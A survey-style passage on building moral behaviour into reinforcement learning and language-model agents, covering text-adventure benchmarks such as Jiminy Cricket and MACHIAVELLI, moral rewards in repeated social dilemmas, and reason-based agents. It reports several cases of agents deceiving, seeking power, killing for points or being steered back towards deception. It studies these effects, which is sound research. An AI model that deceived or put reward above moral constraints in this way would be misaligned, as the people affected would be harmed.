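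Ammanabrolu and colleagues intervened earlier still, in the model that proposes commands. While training it on records of human play, they used Delphi to estimate the probability that each command was bad, and multiplied the command's training loss by one minus that probability. A theft with a 90% probability of being bad gets a tenth of the normal weight, so the model learns to propose few thefts. In the Jiminy Cricket games, this agent behaved harmfully 25% less often than strong earlier agents and played slightly better. Nothing blocks the agent's choices during play, because the model seldom proposes harmful commands.

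### Immorality and progress in Jiminy Cricket

Hendrycks and colleagues started each agent at five different points in every game and averaged the results. Completion is the share of the remaining points that the agent earned. "True labels" means the researchers replaced the classifier with the students' annotations, which they otherwise used only for evaluation.

| Agent | Immorality per episode | Completion |
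|---|---|---|
| Random choice among proposed commands | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| CALM without correction | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward shaping, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward shaping, true labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

The correction reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of points. The paper's tables do not support the 64% reduction stated in its text. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, but two of them, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the total reduction, and in *Starcross* neither agent made any progress. When true labels replaced the classifier's, the agent did almost nothing immoral, so most of the remaining bad behaviour was due to the classifier failing to recognise it.

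Policy shaping did better than reward shaping, but the comparison is not quite fair because the penalty for each immoral action was 10 in policy shaping and only 0.5 in reward shaping. In the troll example, a penalty of 0.5 would leave killing worth about 11.5, so the agent would still choose to kill.

It is also too early to conclude that behaving morally does not lower an agent's game score. These agents earned less than 4% of the available points. The experts finished the games and took few unnecessary immoral actions, but still had an immorality score of 14.12. Some puzzles require immoral actions. In *Zork I*, the player has to kill a troll to get past it, so a strict veto would leave the agent stuck there. Most agents in these experiments were not good enough at the games for this conflict to matter much.

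### Five moral scores in place of one

A single score cannot show whether an act is wrong because it is cruel or because it is disloyal. Two students at Delft University of Technology tried to fix this with moral foundations theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Șerbănescu (2023), in *Balancing Multidimensional Morality and Progression*, replaced the single score with five:

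$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + w\sum_{i=1}^{5} m_i q_i$$

Each $q_i$ scores the action on one foundation, from −3 (bad) to 3 (good). The weight $m_i$ is the importance of that foundation, and *w* is the importance of morality as a whole. Existing classifiers failed to recognise most of the actions in the games, so the students labelled one game, *Suspect*, by hand.

Șerbănescu gave every foundation a weight of 0.2, which turns the five scores back into one average. Equal weights can make a demotion score worse than a killing. Lubbers (2023), in *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text*, lists killing someone as −3 for care and 0 for everything else. A scene in which the player fails to convince a jury and suffers a humiliating demotion gets −1 for care, −1 for fairness and −2 for authority. With equal weights, the killing scores −0.6 and the demotion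 −0.8. Separate scores help people see why an action did badly, but somebody still has to decide how much each foundation matters.

The experiments were small, and their results vary. One of Șerbănescu's agents put morality first and pursued points only when no option had a moral score. It took no immoral actions and ended with 1.81% of the points. An agent that balanced the two ended with 1.34%, although it had peaked higher, and one that considered only morality made no progress. Lubbers found that most agents with extreme moral weights got stuck in loops, while an agent that ignored morality reached about 7%. Șerbănescu warns that the morality-first agent may have succeeded by luck, and that the game *Suspect* suits it because the player has to solve a murder and usually loses by behaving badly.

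### MACHIAVELLI and the price of good behaviour

In 2023 Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a larger suite of 134 games with more than 572,000 scenarios. The agent chooses from a short list of options, so it does not have to invent commands. The labels cover 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as deception and killing, as well as power-seeking and harm to other characters' well-being.

Swoboda and Lauwaert, who prefer text games to gridworlds, used Pan and colleagues' results to argue against the view that technology is always morally neutral. In one of the games, a hunter called Renfrew is aiming a rifle at the player, who can shoot him, grab the rifle or kick his legs from under him. Eliminating Renfrew is one of the game's achievements, so an agent that learns only from points has a reason to shoot. Pan and colleagues' "artificial conscience" corrects Q-values much as in Jiminy Cricket.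 Swoboda and Lauwaert compared the same reinforcement learning agent with and without the conscience, and found that it behaved better with it on ten of the 13 kinds of violation but worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. They suggest that the classifier's training data did not clearly mark white lies as wrong, and that betrayal may sometimes have been the better option, but they could not check this.

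The researchers also tested agents based on GPT-4, which chose actions after reading a prompt. Telling the model to be altruistic and not to lie, steal or harm others reduced every kind of violation except deception, which increased slightly. The best-behaved agent was also told not to care about achievements. This suggests that the games' goals were part of the problem. Some achievements are immoral in themselves, such as one for being very cruel to a child.

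More recent results give a clearer picture of the trade-off. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained agents on ten of the games and then corrected them without any retraining. They turned the Q-values into probabilities and mixed these with probabilities from a classifier for one kind of conduct, such as killing:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)P_{\text{RL}}(a) + \alpha P_{\text{attribute}}(a)$$

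Here $\alpha$ is the classifier's share of the decision. If the trained agent gives shooting a probability of 0.9, the classifier gives it 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the combined agent shoots half the time. In the results below, violations and power-seeking are measured relative to an agent that acts at random, which scores 100. Points are a percentage of those available.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking |
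|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Mixed afterwards, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Mixed afterwards, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |

Training on points alone made the agent much more harmful than random play. Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that their method had the fewest violations, but the agent with a conscience during training seems to have achieved a better trade-off. It kept 93% of the points and removed most of the violations that training on points had added, while mixing in equal parts lost almost half of the points for slightly fewer violations. With $\alpha$ at 1, the agent scored no better than random play.

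The method is more useful for targeting one kind of conduct. When the classifier for killing had full control, agents killed about half as often as they would have by acting at random. However, agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offer a lie as the alternative to violence. Lying to avoid killing someone may well be right, but the classifier scored only killing and so provided no comparison of the two wrongs.

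### Whether a veto makes the agent a judge

Swoboda and Lauwaert argue that these agents embody moral values because they contain a model that ranks options morally and reliably guides their choices. This is a reasonable claim about values, but embodying values in this way requires less of an agent than judging does in the more demanding senses.

There is still some reason to call the corrected agent a judge. It gives an action a high Q-value, queries the classifier and then lowers the value. This roughly corresponds to Sparks's reflective distance, in which a person questions a wish before acting on it. With a large enough penalty, the classifier's verdict overrides the game's points, much as the reason-based robot's recognition of an injured person overrode its delivery reward.

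But the classifier assesses only the proposed action. No part of the system checks whether the training labels were right or whether the game is worth winning. The classifier in Jiminy Cricket also returns a single immorality score, which does not identify a reason such as cruelty or theft. Mujtaba and colleagues' separate classifiers come closer to representing reasons. A large enough reward can also outweigh any finite penalty for wrongdoing, as with the rewarded delivery robot. If the points for killing the troll rose from 12 to 20, the agent would kill it despite the penalty.

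The same mechanism can serve other purposes. In *Persona Dynamics*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an almost identical correction in Jiminy Cricket to give agents personality traits, adding to the Q-values of actions that fitted a trait. Where the expert walkthrough called for a callous act, the agent steered towards psychopathy gave such acts a probability of 25.5%, compared with 1.4% for the agent steered away from it. Mujtaba and colleagues likewise steered agents trained with a conscience back towards deception and killing. This reversibility shows that the correction is not inherently moral, since whoever sets its sign decides which behaviour it encourages. It does not prove that an agent cannot judge, because a person who understands cruelty can use that understanding to be cruel.

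The biggest weakness is that when the classifier flags every option in a dilemma as wrong, the penalties cancel out and the choice depends only on the game's points. Suppose the way out is blocked, so that the agent with a penalty of 10 and a threshold of 0.39 can only kill the troll or steal the bag. The classifier flags both actions, and their values fall from 12 and 9 to 2 and −1. The difference is still 3, so the agent is as likely to kill the troll as it would be without a classifier.

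## Moral rewards in repeated social dilemmas

A designer can reward an agent for moral conduct itself, instead of correcting an agent that pursues points, as in the text games. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) does this with agents that play a simple game against each other thousands of times. The games are small enough that a reader can work out by hand which action each reward favours.

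### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In a social dilemma, each person gains by acting selfishly, but everyone ends up worse off if they all do it. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Tennant and colleagues gave it these payoffs, with the agent's own points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
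|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting earns 4 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other player defects. A selfish player therefore defects in either case, and two selfish players get 2 points each when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating.

The game tests whether an agent resists self-interest. It is less useful for testing how an agent settles a conflict between duties. It is not necessarily a moral dilemma, because a player who cooperates loses points but breaches no moral requirement. Unlike the trolley gridworlds, it contains a second agent that is also learning and may take advantage of the first.

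Tennant and colleagues also used two related games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, two cooperators get 4 points each, and two defectors get 1 each, the worst result for both. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 2. In the Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 5 each, the best result for both, and two defectors get 2 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. The reason to defect is greed in the Volunteer's Dilemma, fear of an uncooperative partner in the Stag Hunt, and both in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

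### Rewards from three ethical theories

A selfish agent's reward is simply its own points. The moral agents instead receive an intrinsic reward, which the agent calculates from a moral standard that the researchers have given it. Tennant and colleagues took one such reward from utilitarianism, one from deontology and two from virtue ethics, which they represent by the virtues of equality and kindness:

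$$R_{\text{utilitarian}} = r_M + r_O$$

$$R_{\text{deontological}} = \begin{cases} -\xi & \text{if the agent defects and the other cooperated last round} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$R_{\text{equality}} = 1 - \frac{|r_M - r_O|}{r_M + r_O}$$

$$R_{\text{kindness}} = \begin{cases} \xi & \text{if the agent cooperates} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_M$ is the moral agent's points in the current round and $r_O$ is the other player's. The constant $\xi$ is 5, the same as the largest payoff in the three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the formulas give these rewards:

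| Agent's move, other's move | Selfish | Utilitarian | Deontological, if the other cooperated last round | Equality | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 5 | −5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 2 | 4 | −5 | 1 | 0 |

The utilitarian agent should always cooperate, since this raises the two players' total payoff from 5 to 6 against a cooperator and from 4 to 5 against a defector. The kindness agent should also always cooperate, because its reward does not depend on the other player. The deontological agent must not defect against someone who has just cooperated, but if the other player has just defected, either move earns 0, so it may cooperate or defect.

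The equality agent should make the same move as the other player. Two players who keep defecting score 1 each round, the same as two who cooperate, so this measure does not penalise players for being equally badly off. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) is about correcting social incentives in asymmetric dilemmas, where the players' positions differ and equal results may not be fair.

Tennant and colleagues also built a mixed agent that gives equality and kindness a weight of 0.5 each, with the kindness reward scaled down to 1. Against a defector, it gets 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting, so it should cooperate.

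### How the agents treated one another

Each pair of agents played 10,000 rounds and learned by Q-learning. An agent saw only both players' moves from the previous round. It acted at random at first, then less and less often as training went on. Tennant and colleagues repeated this 100 times for every pair and recorded how both agents were playing at the end.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents always cooperated with one another, and the selfish agent exploited all four in every run.

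The utilitarian agent's reward favours cooperating with a defector in any single round, but doing so every round is a poor strategy. The agent could have played tit for tat, copying the other player's last move. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, a selfish player who meets tit for tat collects 30 points by always cooperating and 22 by always defecting. That gives the selfish player a reason to cooperate, and the two players together would then earn 6 points a round instead of 5. A person who cared about the total would probably have tried to change the other player's behaviour, but Q-learning estimates what each move is worth given how that player currently behaves, and does not plan how to change that behaviour.

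The deontological agent also kept cooperating with the selfish one, which its norm does not require. Its Q-values start at 0, and after the other player defects, both moves earn 0, so neither can change those values. The agent may therefore have kept cooperating because of how the program breaks ties, rather than because of the norm.

The other two games were less harsh on the moral agents:

| Game | Selfish agent cooperates with the four cooperative agents | Selfish agent exploits them |
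|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% of runs | 100% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Over 40% | 56–57% |
| Stag Hunt | Over 55% | Up to 43% |

These percentages depend on how training unfolds as well as on the rewards. In the Stag Hunt, a selfish agent earns 4 points by exploiting a cooperator but would earn 5 by cooperating, so exploitation fails to maximise its own reward. Early in training, while the other player still moves at random, cooperating and defecting both earn 3 points on average. Some agents may have settled on defection before their partner began to cooperate reliably.

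The equality agent did worst among the moral agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half of the runs, and an equality agent exploited more cooperative agents in 15–20% of runs. It even produced less equality than agents with other moral rewards. Tennant and colleagues attribute these results to slow learning and report that the agent became cooperative with longer training. This explanation makes sense when the partner always cooperates, but two equality agents have no reason to stop defecting against each other.

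Tennant and colleagues describe their agents as very simplified versions of the ethical theories. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi study whole populations of such learners, in which new patterns may emerge. They also suggested mixing selfish and moral rewards to make agents harder to exploit, and later tried this with a language model.

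### Moral rewards for a language model

Developers usually train language models on human ratings of their answers, so the values a model learns remain implicit in the ratings. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, replaced the ratings with formulas. They chose Gemma 2, a very small open language model with two billion parameters, because many agents will have to run on cheap devices.

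Each prompt contained a payoff table, both players' last moves and the question of which action would achieve the highest possible score. The model had to answer "action1" or "action2". The prompt did not mention the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation or defection, so that the model would not simply reproduce text about the game from its pretraining data. Because the question was about the highest score, a model with a moral reward had to learn to answer it without simply taking the most points for itself.

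Two cooperators now got 3 points each, and two defectors got 1 each. A player who defected against a cooperator got 4, and the cooperator got 0. Tennant and colleagues trained the model for 1,000 episodes with PPO, the algorithm also used in MoralityGym, against either tit for tat or another copy of the model that was also learning. The penalty was 3 for breaking the deontological norm and 6 for any answer other than the two permitted ones.

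The model learned to defect when its reward was its own points. Defecting against tit for tat is short-sighted, because it earns 4 points once and then 1 per round, while steady cooperation earns 3 per round. The model learned to cooperate when trained with the utilitarian reward. With the deontological reward, it also learned to cooperate in general, and it almost never defected against a player who had just cooperated.

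The researchers also added the deontological penalty to the model's own points. After the other player has cooperated, defecting now earns 4 − 3 = 1 against a cooperator and 1 − 3 = −2 against a defector, compared with 3 and 0 for cooperating. After the other player has defected, there is no penalty, so defecting earns more. The combined reward therefore favours tit for tat, which is much harder to exploit than always cooperating. The trained model did avoid defecting against cooperators, and otherwise cooperated about as often as it defected. This is roughly what one would expect when two players copy each other, since they repeat whatever moves they started with.

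Tennant and colleagues at least partly reversed a model's selfish strategy by changing its reward. They rewarded the model for its own points for 500 episodes, then switched to a moral reward for another 500. It became more cooperative, but less so than models that had moral rewards throughout. The researchers call this unlearning, by which they mean that the model changes its priorities, not that it loses the ability to play selfishly. They report that in later tests the retrained models played much like the purely moral ones, but also that every model without a purely moral training history cooperated less and did worse by moral standards.

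### From one game to others

A model that had learned a moral principle should apply it in unfamiliar games. Tennant and colleagues tested their models in four such games against an opponent that moved at random, and renamed the actions "action3" and "action4". They measured moral regret, the difference between the highest moral reward a model could have earned and the moral reward it earned.

The deontological model had very little regret in any game. It responded to what the other player had done, usually defecting after a defection and almost never after cooperation. The utilitarian model did less well because it cooperated whatever the payoffs were. In Defective Coordination, one of the games, two defectors get 4 points each, two cooperators get 1 each, and players who make different moves get nothing. Against a random opponent, defecting produces an average total of 4 points between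 the two players, and cooperating produces only 1. A utilitarian should therefore defect, but the model kept cooperating. It had learned the action that maximised the total in its training game and did not recalculate the total when the payoffs changed.

Some of the apparent transfer may also have come from the prompt's layout. In all five games, cooperation was the first action in the table and had the lower number. When the researchers reversed both the rows and the columns, the selfish model cooperated more than the deontological and utilitarian ones. Reversing only one of them made little difference. They also went back to the original action names and swapped their meanings, so that "action2" meant cooperating. The selfish model kept choosing "action2" and therefore appeared very moral, while the moral models appeared worse.

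A fixed preference for one name or position could explain much of the utilitarian model's success, since that model nearly always chose the same action, but it cannot explain why the deontological model treated cooperators and defectors differently. When the prompt described two friends sharing the cleaning of a flat and didn't mention points, the models' choices were closer to random, although the moral models still leaned towards cooperation. Tennant and colleagues also tried telling an untrained model to follow a moral value, but it rarely gave a permitted answer, so they could not usefully compare this approach with moral training.

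*MoralReason* (2025) similarly argues that the training and test games in this work are too alike to show that a moral framework generalises, and that training only the final choice ignores the reasoning behind it. It proposes training the reasoning as well. This might help people understand how a model reached its decision, though a model can also learn to write reasoning that earns reward.

Another successor, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), starts from similar formulas but uses supervised learning. For a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, it calculates the best choices for a selfish player and for a morally motivated one, then trains GPT-4o to reproduce them. The moral formula is still the standard, but the model learns from the formula's answers instead of from rewards for its own.

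Language models without such training are also sensitive to the type of game. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested several in dilemmas about matters such as privacy and green production. All of them cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a common fund. This may be because a player in the public goods game can contribute a little and get partial credit.

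### Virtues in BridgeWorld

Tennant and colleagues turn a virtue into a reward for a type of action or result. Stenseke's *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (2022) instead treats virtues as dispositions that the agent develops through experience. Howard and Muntean had proposed something similar, but Stenseke ran his agents in a simulated world.

In Stenseke's general design, an input network classifies the situation and passes it to the network for the relevant virtue, which chooses an action. Another network classifies the outcome. A reward system named after *eudaimonia* (flourishing) then checks whether the agent has more or less of whatever it is supposed to strive for. A learning system named after *phronesis* (practical wisdom) strengthens the virtue if the outcome was good and weakens it if it was bad. He gives this role to learning because Aristotle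 thought that practical wisdom required experience.

The experiments use a much simpler version, in which courage, generosity and honesty are each a single number between −1 and 1. A threshold turns each number into a decision. The scale follows Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two vices, so −1 stands for a deficiency and 1 for an excess. For courage, these are cowardice and recklessness.

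BridgeWorld has 100 agents living on an island without food. Every day, each agent crosses a bridge to one of four other islands, only one of which has food at any time. Each agent has a 10% chance of falling into the water on the way out. Agents can ask where the food is, call for help when they fall in, and beg when they are hungry. The agents they ask can tell the truth or lie, attempt a rescue or walk on, and share food or keep it. Helping brings no immediate benefit to the helper, but any agent may need help later. This makes BridgeWorld a tragedy of the commons, in which choices that suit each individual harm the group.

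The rescue rule shows why a middle value of courage might be best. The strength of the current, *d*, varies between −1 and 1, and an agent attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than *d*. The attempt succeeds with a probability of (1 − *d*)/2, and otherwise both agents drown. If only one agent is there to help, an attempt leaves 1 − *d* survivors on average, while walking on always leaves one. A rescue is therefore worth attempting only when *d* is below 0, and an agent with a courage of 0 attempts only those rescues. That agent leaves an average of 1.25 survivors out of two, compared with 1 for both a complete coward and an agent that attempts every rescue.

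Stenseke compared three versions of the eudaimonic reward. A selfish agent's reward rises when it refuses to help and falls when it takes a risk or gives food away. A second type of agent seeks praise and avoids blame from others, who praise truth-telling, rescues and sharing. The third version combines selfish and selfless aims. In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of a moral exemplar, an agent with the same type of reward that was more successful at obtaining it. New agents replaced those that died and usually started with the average of two surviving agents' virtues.

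Stenseke ran each version ten times for 1,000 days. His death rate is the number of deaths per day divided by five, which the table converts back:

| Reward | Deaths per day | Deaths per day with exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 12.3 | – |
| Selfish | 15.2 | 20.4 |
| Praise and blame | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| Selfish and selfless hybrid | 9.2 | 9.0 |

The hybrid agents had the fewest deaths. Agents that learned from praise and blame did hardly better than those that did not learn at all, especially given that the results without learning varied by about 2.5 deaths per day between sets of runs. Stenseke attributes this to praise encouraging reckless rescues and excessive generosity. Without learning, the most self-sacrificing agents tended to die before they could pass on their virtues.

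Exemplars slightly helped the hybrid agents but made the selfish ones much worse. This is not surprising, since agents choose exemplars by their own standard, and a selfish agent therefore learns from whichever agent has been most successfully selfish.

BridgeWorld also leaves out conflicts between virtues, which are the hardest part of having several. Each situation involves only one virtue, so an agent never has to choose between honesty and kindness, for example. Stenseke acknowledges this, and also that a low death rate does not capture values such as justice and freedom.

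### Does the agent only pursue a number?

The main argument for moral rewards is that they make the moral standard explicit. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) places methods on a continuum. At one end, designers write strict rules, which can miss situations or contradict one another. In one of Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot caught between two laws runs in circles instead of finishing its task and puts its human colleagues in danger. At the other end, a system infers values from human behaviour or ratings, and nobody can readily inspect what it has learned. Moral rewards fall in between, since people state the principle and the agent learns how to act on it.

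People can quickly read the deontological reward and object to it. They can change the penalty, add another virtue or replace the theory. Before any training begins, they can see from the payoff table that the equality reward is the same whether both players do equally badly or equally well. They cannot inspect or revise a reward this way when a neural network has derived it from thousands of human ratings.

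Some moral rewards are easier to use outside a game than others. A utilitarian agent has to know how many points the other player received, while an agent following the deontological norm only has to remember the other player's last move. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tries to get agents to cooperate without observing others' rewards, which would remove this difficulty for agents that care about others' results.

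The objection is that the agent still pursues a numerical reward that happens to track morality. It cooperates because cooperation increases its reward, and it would betray its partner just as readily if the designer reversed the reward's sign. The selfish and moral agents in these experiments have different rewards but learn and choose in the same way.

The phrase "happens to" is unfair to the deontological agent. The agent is penalised if and only if it breaks the norm, so the link between the two is more than a correlation. The agent also represents whether the other player has just cooperated, which is the relevant fact, and its Q-values for defecting depend on it. It may well act for a reason in the weak functional sense. The kindness agent has a weaker claim to this, because nothing about the other player affects its reward.

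Even so, an agent that is also rewarded for points can break the norm if betrayal earns enough of them. Suppose the language model with the combined reward predicts that a partner who has just cooperated will do so again. If betraying the partner earned 7 points instead of 4, defecting would be worth 7 − 3 = 4 after the penalty for breaking the norm, while cooperating would still be worth 3. An agent that maximised this reward would defect, like the delivery robot that drives past an injured person when the customer pays more.

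Tennant and colleagues argue that moral alignment differs in kind from optimising an agent to complete a task, because people disagree about values, there are few agreed answers to learn from, and a moral principle should apply in many environments. These are good reasons for stating the principle openly and letting users change it. But their agents still learn by maximising the resulting reward, and Tennant and colleagues deliberately leave open who should choose the values. They also assume that a number can represent moral quality, which some critics deny.

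Stenseke considers a similar objection, that his agents are consequentialists in disguise because outcomes determine what they learn. He replies that outcomes guide the learning, but the agent's character produces its actions. This is true in BridgeWorld, where an agent that sees somebody fall into the water compares its courage with the current and does not calculate the consequences. But any trained policy works in much the same way. Tennant and colleagues' selfish agent also defects out of habit, without calculating. The reply therefore distinguishes Stenseke's agents from agents that calculate the consequences of every act, but not from other reinforcement learners.

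He also formally describes the agent's goal as maximising its expected eudaimonic reward over time, which has the same form as the discounted return in ordinary reinforcement learning. Aristotle's practical wisdom includes good judgement about what is worth pursuing, whereas in BridgeWorld the designer decides this in advance. With more experience, an agent with the selfish reward can simply become more consistent at letting others drown.

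## Agents that learn reasons from a moral judge

Baum and colleagues doubted that moral rewards are a sound basis for a moral agent, and proposed an agent that learns reasons from corrections. Dargasz, a member of the group, later built and tested it for her thesis. The reason-based robot in the introduction is a simplified version of this agent.

### The objection to moral rewards

A designer who uses moral rewards has to decide how many points to award for a rescue, how many to deduct for pushing someone off a bridge, and how both compare with delivering a parcel. Baum and colleagues object that this assumes moral quality can be quantified and requires a philosophically difficult model of how moral and practical aims interact. They add that an agent that simply takes the action with the highest estimated return cannot properly justify what it did. We would not accept a higher expected return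 as a justification from a person who had pushed someone off a bridge.

Dargasz argues that moral rewards also commit the designer to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. This is a little too strong, because a reward can depend on the act itself, as the penalty for betraying a cooperator did in the last section. But the sizes of the rewards still determine which duty takes priority, as they did for the rewarded delivery robot.

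One alternative is to write the moral rules beforehand. Emery Neufeld and colleagues built a "normative supervisor" that removes any action that breaks a preset rule, and tested it on a version of Pac-Man in which the player must not eat ghosts. Dargasz thinks that this ties the agent to a deontological theory instead, and that somebody has to get the full set of rules right before the agent starts. The supervisor also only forbids actions, so it can't require the agent to pull someone out of the water.

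People often make moral decisions without a settled moral theory. If you see someone drowning, you take that as a reason to help, and if it conflicts with another reason, you decide which matters more. Dargasz wanted an agent that could do something similar and learn its reasons case by case.

### From facts to a permitted action

The agent's environment is the narrow bridge from Dargasz's dilemma, where it must deliver a parcel. It can move in four directions, stay still, or pull somebody out of a neighbouring water cell.

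A labelling function written by the designer reports which morally relevant facts hold at the moment. There are only two of them: *B*, that a person is on the bridge, and *D*, that a person is in the water. The agent connects these facts to duties through default rules, which come from the philosopher John Horty's account of reasoning. A default rule holds unless something overrides it. A fully trained agent has these two:

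$$\delta_1: B \rightarrow \varphi_C \qquad\qquad \delta_2: D \rightarrow \varphi_R$$

The duty $\varphi_C$ is to push nobody off the bridge, and $\varphi_R$ is to rescue whoever is in the water as quickly as possible. The agent has a priority order, in which $\delta_1 < \delta_2$ means that the rescue rule takes priority if the two conflict. The order ranks the rules without weighting them, so nobody has to assign a numerical value to a life.

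The agent then checks whether the duties conflict. Let $T_1^{\varphi}(s)$ be the set of actions that it could take next in state *s* while complying with duty $\varphi$. Two duties conflict if these sets have no action in common:

$$T_1^{\varphi_C}(s) \cap T_1^{\varphi_R}(s) = \emptyset$$

Suppose the agent is standing directly above a person on the bridge and somebody is drowning further down. The duty not to push permits every action except "down". The duty to rescue permits only "down", because the fastest rescue begins with that move, so no action satisfies both duties.

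To decide which duty binds it, the agent looks for what Horty calls a proper scenario, a set of rules that an ideal reasoner could accept together. A set *S* is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding given *S*:

$$S = \text{Triggered}(S) \setminus \big(\text{Conflicted}(S) \cup \text{Defeated}(S)\big)$$

A rule is triggered if its fact holds. It is conflicted if its duty contradicts the duties that follow from *S*, and defeated if a triggered rule of higher priority contradicts it. In the bridge dilemma there are four sets to check:

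| Rules in the set | Proper without a priority? | Proper if δ₁ < δ₂? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No, it leaves out rules that apply | No, it leaves out a rule that applies |
| δ₁ (do not push) | Yes | No, δ₂ defeats δ₁ |
| δ₂ (rescue) | Yes | Yes |
| Both | No, the duties conflict | No, the duties conflict |

If several sets are proper, the agent picks one at random so that it does not freeze.

How the agent then acts depends on the kind of duty. Dargasz treats rescue as a moral goal, so a network trained to rescue people takes control until no one is left in the water. She treats not pushing people as a moral constraint, so the agent can continue its delivery. The delivery network ranks the actions by Q-value, and a filter she calls a moral shield selects the highest-ranked action that complies with the constraint.

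### What a correction changes

The agent starts with no rules. After each action, a moral judge can stay silent or name a duty the agent should have fulfilled and the fact that was the reason for it. If the agent lacks a rule connecting the two, it adds one. It also ranks that rule above the rules it just acted on.

Here is how an agent could arrive at its final choice in the dilemma:

1. Somebody falls into the water, and the agent carries on with its delivery. The judge tells it that it should have rescued the person because the person was in the water. It adds $\delta_2$. It had not acted on any rule, so there is nothing to rank the new one against.
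2. On another trip, the agent walks into someone on the bridge. The judge objects, and the agent adds $\delta_1$.
3. The agent now meets both facts at once. It has no priority, picks $\delta_1$ at random, and the shield removes "down". The delivery network moves it left, and the person in the water gets no help. The judge says again that it should have attempted a rescue. The agent already has that rule, so only the order changes, to $\delta_1 < \delta_2$.
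4. In the next dilemma, only the set with $\delta_2$ is proper. The rescue network takes over and moves the agent down, into the person on the bridge.

A correction of this kind gives the agent more information than a penalty of −1, which would leave it to work out what it had done wrong. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes AJAR, a system that uses moral arguments to judge a learner's decisions but doesn't pass those arguments on to the learner. Each of its judging agents is responsible for one moral value and considers arguments for and against the learner's last decision. The judging agents then convert these arguments into numerical rewards, and the learner updates its Q-values with the combined result.

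The update rule has a weakness. Suppose the agent knows only the rule against pushing, which its judge ranks above the rule to rescue. One person is on the bridge and another is in the water, but the agent could reach the swimmer without pushing anyone. It heads for the delivery point, and the judge tells it to rescue. The agent adds the rescue rule and ranks it above the rule against pushing, even though the two duties did not conflict. In a later dilemma it therefore pushes someone, and the judge corrects it. Each rule now ranks above the other, so each defeats the other and neither binds the agent.

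The published algorithm adds priorities but never deletes them. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent feedback from people could be a problem, but the judge in this example is consistent. Dargasz's judge ranked the rescue higher, so her experiments probably would not have exposed this fault.

### Training and testing on the bridge

Dargasz's main test uses a 7-by-7 grid. One person crosses the bridge, and another walks along the southern shore and falls into the water at a particular spot. Nothing is random once an episode begins. A collision on the bridge always pushes the person off, and anyone in the water drowns after a fixed time. The agent cannot observe how much time is left.

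She trained three networks separately. The delivery and rescue networks each had 3,000 episodes of deep Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.9. The third network, used to guard the bridge, was trained on 30,000 random positions to find the action most likely to push somebody. The shield blocks any action that this network scores above 0.8. Finally, the agent received corrections for 100 episodes.

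The judge was a program that already contained both rules and their order of priority. The training therefore showed that the agent could learn two rules and their order from a consistent program. Dargasz did not test the agent with human judges.

Training still used rewards. The delivery network received a reward of 1 for delivering the parcel, and the rescue network received its reward only when nobody was left in the water. Dargasz avoided rewarding each rescue because the network might then have pushed people in to rescue them. As printed, her formula would also give the reward when the last person in the water drowns, since drowned people leave the map, but the test results suggest that the actual program did not do this.

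For comparison, she trained an agent on a single reward with the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which finds the smallest sufficient weight for the moral part. That weight was 0.53 if the agent always started in the same place and 3.56 if it could start anywhere. The larger figure comes from a state in which the agent is one step from its destination and has to turn back for a drowning person. She reports a weight of 3.45 for the training itself, slightly below the minimum, and does not explain the difference. Each agent then completed 1,000 test episodes:

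| | Reason-based agent | Reward-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Successful rescues | 631 | 874 |
| Pushes off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

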